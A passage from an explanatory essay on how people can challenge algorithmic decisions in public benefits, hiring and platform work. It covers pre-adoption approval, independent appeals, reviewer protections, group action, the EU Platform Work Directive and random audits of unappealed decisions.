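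Objections to a particular court can be valid too, since no company should have to obey every country's laws everywhere. One way to assess such an objection is to ask where the company accepts that someone could challenge it. Clearview's position in Europe leaves the people in its database with no European authority that can make it pay. Workday, which has its headquarters in California, argued that the state's law didn't apply, a position Lin called "odd", according to Law360. Arkansas's demand that people use internal appeals first would be reasonable if those appeals could correct the problem, but much less so if the people who hear them can't change the algorithm.

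Trade secret claims raise the question of whether a restriction narrower than full secrecy would protect the owner. For example, a court can let an independent expert examine source code without publishing it. But participants in Idaho needed the manual to understand their own assessments, so showing it only to an expert would have left them dependent on that expert. Legal privilege is instead meant to let companies seek frank advice from their lawyers. It protects Workday's own tests, but the plaintiffs can still try to prove discrimination with other evidence.

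A vendor's denial of responsibility is easier to assess when compared with its contracts and advertising. If the vendor tells a court that recruiters consider every applicant but tells customers that they will no longer need to read most applications, the court has good reason to doubt what the vendor told it.

Delay is harder to judge, and Winmill considered each of the Idaho department's explanations separately. He accepted that it had acted reasonably in choosing the SIS-A, since nobody seemed to have foreseen the dispute over the manual. He was less convinced by its explanation for missing the 2022 deadline. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the department said the conditions would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. Winmill agreed there were good reasons to avoid this, but the department hadn't looked for money to run both,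 and it had postponed the new system without asking the court for more time.

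## Which arrangements give a challenge more force?

The people whose budgets Idaho cut had to sue before anybody outside the department could examine the formula. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should have to justify a system before they adopt it. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents, and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

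Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, and so share the loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR. Fourteen emphasise the discretion of the judge or caseworker who uses the software, but in most of the studies Green cites, people were poor at telling when not to follow it. Police officers in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

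The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. They suggest reviewers should understand the system and consider all relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

Green also argues that oversight policies protect the people who chose the system. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no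 reason to use a score that can't change any decisions.

### Approval before adoption

Green proposes that agencies first rule out uses that violate basic rights, in which he includes police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can largely automate the decision. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency could add an algorithm only if studies showed that it improved their decisions.

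These studies have to test people and software together. Suppose Dana's caseworkers decide 80 per cent of old claims correctly by themselves, the software decides 88 per cent correctly, and caseworkers who see its score decide 84 per cent correctly. The agency will get 84 per cent accuracy, although the vendor will advertise 88. Green recommends laboratory tests with ordinary people, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use.

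The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. This would give the public or elected officials the final decision on whether to adopt a system, which none of the oversight policies he reviewed does.

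However, he offers no evidence that Cambridge's procedure has led to better systems. An elected body also may not protect unpopular people. Robodebt, for example, began as an elected government's budget measure. In Pennsylvania, public hearings on the sentencing tool led to a version that judges ignored. The council would also not vote on software that an employee buys with a government card, or on a feature that a vendor adds after the vote, unless the rules covered both.

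Another objection is that Green asks more of new software than of the staff it would assist. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop 15 per cent of 24,000 payments a year, and tests suggest that a new tool would reduce this to 10 per cent. If approval took a year, 1,200 payments would be wrongly stopped that the tool would have let through. If the tests were misleading and the tool would increase the number of payments wrongly stopped, the delay would protect people.

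Green's evidence on overrides is also mixed. He acknowledges that Allegheny's call workers caught many of the software's errors, and that better training or design could improve oversight. His review is a good reason not to make a reviewer the only safeguard. But even a system that passed all his tests would make some mistakes, so people would still need a way to appeal.

### A binding appeal to an independent body

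A binding appeal takes the final say over one case away from the organisation. For this to work, someone outside the organisation has to appoint and pay the people who hear appeals, and the organisation has to carry out their decisions. They also need the power to decide disputed facts. A court that can only check whether an agency followed its procedure can't decide whether a person had one job or two.

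The evidence for independent appeals is mostly indirect. For example, the inspector general suggested that automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers more careful with first appeals. But independence doesn't help much if the rule itself is harsh. The Dutch Council of State was independent of the benefits office, yet for years it upheld the all-or-nothing rule that ruined parents.

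The burden of proof also affects how much force a challenge has. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of a system should have to show that a decision was fair. Under that rule, a Robodebt claimant who couldn't find a six-year-old payslip would have won unless the department had better evidence than an average of their income. The drawback is that an agency with poor records will sometimes lose a case even though its decision was right.

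Some submitters in the study by Lyons and colleagues objected that human review adds time and expense, doesn't scale, and brings in the reviewer's own biases. Automatic referral needn't be very expensive, because it covers only the disputed cases. If Dana's agency received 300 appeals a month and rejected 120, an outside body spending two hours on each rejected appeal would need about one and a half full-time staff.

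Delay can do more harm than the fee for a hearing. If appeals take two months, a claimant may lose her home before she wins. The agency could keep paying until the appeal ends, as Idaho's participants keep their highest budget while they wait for a new system. If the benefit is 800 dollars a month and 100 of the 300 appellants eventually lose, the agency will have paid them 160,000 dollars that it may never recover. Some people with weak cases would also appeal just to keep receiving payments. But the other 200 would get their rent money on time, and the agency would have a financial reason to decide appeals quickly.

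### Reviewers who can afford to disagree

Most cases never reach an outside body, so the agency's own reviewers still matter. A manager who has to meet a savings target shouldn't appraise the people who review stopped payments. Reviewers shouldn't have a target for agreeing with the software, and the agency shouldn't punish them for overriding it in good faith.

The case for protecting reviewers is based on accounts of what happens when they are unprotected, such as those from naviHealth and Poland's employment offices. No study in either setting compared protected reviewers with unprotected ones.

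Protecting reviewers from sanctions also has a drawback if they aren't good at spotting errors. In the earlier invented example of 100 recommendations, a reviewer who fears no sanction corrects more errors but also overturns more correct recommendations.

One way to give a challenge a better chance is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green reports that this can make people better at using algorithmic advice. He also suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, which an agency can do without counting each override against the person who made it.

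Some agencies require staff to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm. Green thinks researchers should test whether this helps, but it makes disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing. An agency could instead ask for a short reason whether staff follow the algorithm or override it. At three minutes each, writing reasons for 2,000 decisions a month would take 100 hours.

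More discretion may also make the result depend on which reviewer gets the case. An agency can measure this by allocating cases at random and comparing reviewers' decisions. Suppose two reviewers get 200 cases each, and one restores payment in 30 per cent while the other does so in 60 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than ten points, so the two are almost certainly applying different standards. Their manager can then have both decide the same 50 cases and discuss their disagreements. This addresses the inconsistency without requiring either reviewer to follow the score.

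### A duty to correct similar cases

During Robodebt, the department accepted its defeats in the tribunal but carried on averaging other people's income, so binding appeals wouldn't have stopped the scheme. If agencies had a duty to apply a successful appeal to similar cases, they would have to appeal against the ruling by a fixed date or correct every decision to which the same reasoning applied.

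Suppose Dana wins because of the duplicate payroll entry. The agency then searches a year of stopped claims for people with two identical entries from one employer, and finds 600. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes 200 hours. If 450 turn out to be duplicates, one appeal has led the agency to correct 451 decisions, most of them for people who never complained. The agency also has a good reason to repair the matching rule, since otherwise it will have to repeat the search.

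Extending a successful appeal to other people's cases works best when a database query can find the fault. It would have worked well for debts based on averaging. When an appeal turns on whose money was in a bank account, the agency can identify other people with unexplained deposits, but it still has to ask each of them where the money came from. When a risk model is sometimes wrong by design, one overturned score may not be evidence about anyone else's.

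The duty would also change how agencies behave in appeals. With thousands of cases at stake, an agency might send a barrister to argue against a claimant who has no lawyer. Or it might pay her just before the hearing to avoid a ruling, much as Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs. The duty would therefore have to cover cases that the agency concedes, and claimants in test cases would need funded representation. A mistaken ruling would also affect other cases, so a higher body would need to be able to correct it quickly.

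### Challenging as a group

Claimants who act together can also demand a change to the system themselves. A group can share the cost of an expert, compare records that look harmless individually, and continue when one member gives up or settles. Acting together also helps people who would be afraid to complain alone. *Contestability on the Margins*, Harvard CRCS's summary of research in India and the United States, lists fear as one of the barriers.

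Group litigation is expensive, though. By June 2019, the two sides in the subpostmasters' case had spent about 47,000 pounds per claimant, compared with quantified damages of about 32,000 pounds per claimant. Few groups can raise that much money, and those with wealthier members or a sympathetic story will find it easier.

Workers can sometimes object before a system is in use, which is easier than challenging it later. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by employees, to introduce software that monitors their conduct or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This gives employees power over the rules, but self-employed couriers and drivers don't have a works council.

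The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with both problems. It covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, drivers and cleaners. If a platform directs and controls their work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or change them substantially, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). This gives the representatives less power than a German works council has, because the platform can still go ahead if they object.

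Individual workers get stronger protection than under Article 22. According to Punto Informatico's *Gig economy*, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and workers can demand an explanation and a human review. EU countries must also protect workers from retaliation for using their rights and provide impartial ways to settle disputes.

Article 10 of the Directive protects the reviewers too. Platforms must give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them, and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. A supervisor could presumably still mistreat a reviewer in ways that are hard to prove, and if two employees approved every deactivation in seconds, their reviews would be no better than those the Amsterdam court rejected. But the rule does address reviewers' incentives, which most laws on human review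 leave out.

Most workers can't yet rely on national laws that put these rights into effect. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Europinione, *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma*, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the Directive into effect (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026).

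In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court may fine them. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the Directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

Countries will implement the Directive differently. Poland's draft goes further than the Directive requires and would let the labour inspectorate reclassify workers as employees, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Europinione reports that the trade union researcher Silvia Rainone sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the Directive to weaken labour law in other sectors. Because the four laws are so new, nobody can yet say whether the Directive has changed how platforms review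 suspensions.

### Auditing 400 decisions that nobody appealed

Appeals, even collective ones, depend on somebody complaining, and people with money, confidence or a good lawyer are more likely to do so. A random audit also covers decisions about people who did not complain.

Suppose Dana's agency stops 24,000 payments in a year. People appeal 2,000 of these decisions and win 1,200. An auditor draws 400 files at random from the other 22,000 and finds that 60 of the decisions, or 15 per cent, were wrong. If *p* is the share found to be wrong and *n* the number of files, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is about

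1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Here that comes to 3.5 percentage points. The agency probably made between about 2,500 and 4,100 wrong decisions that nobody appealed, at least twice as many as it corrected. Based on the appeal figures alone, the number could have been anywhere from zero to 22,000.

With 400 files, the margin of error is at most 4.9 percentage points, which occurs when half the decisions are wrong. The margin hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so 400 files would also be enough for a much larger agency. At half an hour per file, the audit takes 200 hours, or about five weeks for one person. Halving the margin would take 1,600 files. A group that makes up a tenth of claimants would have only about 40 files in the sample, with a margin of up to 15 points, so an auditor who suspects discrimination should draw extra files from that group.

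The formula accounts only for sampling error, so it misses mistakes by the auditors. Suppose 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, and auditors recognise 80 per cent of those but also judge 5 per cent of the correct decisions to be wrong. They would report an error rate of nearly 9 per cent. Having two auditors read each file separately, without seeing the score, would show how often they disagree, but it would double the work.

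Neither the agency nor its vendor should run the audit, since both may prefer not to know the result. A national audit office or an inspector general could run it, given the legal power to choose the files, obtain them without advance warning and publish the findings. The auditors also need a log that contains more than a score and a signature.

| What the log must contain | What the auditor can do with it |
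|---|---|
| Every decision, including those that software made alone | Draw a sample from the complete list |
| Whether the person appealed, and the result | Separate appealed from unappealed decisions |
| The data as they stood on the day, and their source | Find errors that somebody has since corrected |
| The score, the threshold and the version of the software | Check whether the software applied its own rule |
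| The reviewer's first opinion, final decision, reasons and time spent | Judge whether the review was real |
| The notice sent to the person, and any proof of delivery | See whether the person had a chance to appeal |

Auditors still can't tell from the log that a deposit was a gift for somebody's medicine, so they must be able to contact the affected people and ask for documents. If the auditors leave out people who don't reply, the sample is no longer random, and if they assume those decisions were right, they may miss the people in the most trouble.

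Outside auditors can also become too close to the organisation, especially if it pays them, supplies their data or might hire them again. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* draws on work its authors did alongside the developers of AI for the German police, and acknowledges that this closeness affects how much room there is to challenge a system. Secure funding and fixed terms help, but a narrow remit can do as much damage as an auditor's closeness to the organisation. Dutch government auditors saw Palmen's memo but left it out of their report because it was out of scope. Such an omission would be harder if claimants' organisations helped set the scope and rechecked some anonymised files.

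An audit by itself gives nobody the power to change a decision. Managers can receive a finding that the error rate is 15 per cent and do nothing, just as they ignored legal advice. An audit has more force if a law sets out in advance what the agency must do, for example restore the 60 payments at once and suspend automatic stops if the error rate is above 10 per cent.

### What job applicants prefer

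People who face these decisions value some arrangements much more than others. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. They randomly varied the systems' features, including how many qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected, to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a system.

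| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
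| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |

Applicants valued an appeal hardly more when wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and the same was true of the bias audit and the option of a human evaluation. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, it should have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think applicants may partly value these procedures for their own sake, perhaps because they convey respect. However, the participants learned only that a review was available, not how often it succeeded, so they could not tell a thorough review from a symbolic one.

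Participants' preferences are a good reason to offer human involvement, but they don't show which kind works. When an AI screens applicants first and a human decides among the rest, the human never sees the applicants the AI rejected. Participants liked this arrangement almost as much as one in which a human made every decision, so an employer could win most of the approval without having anyone read the rejected applications.
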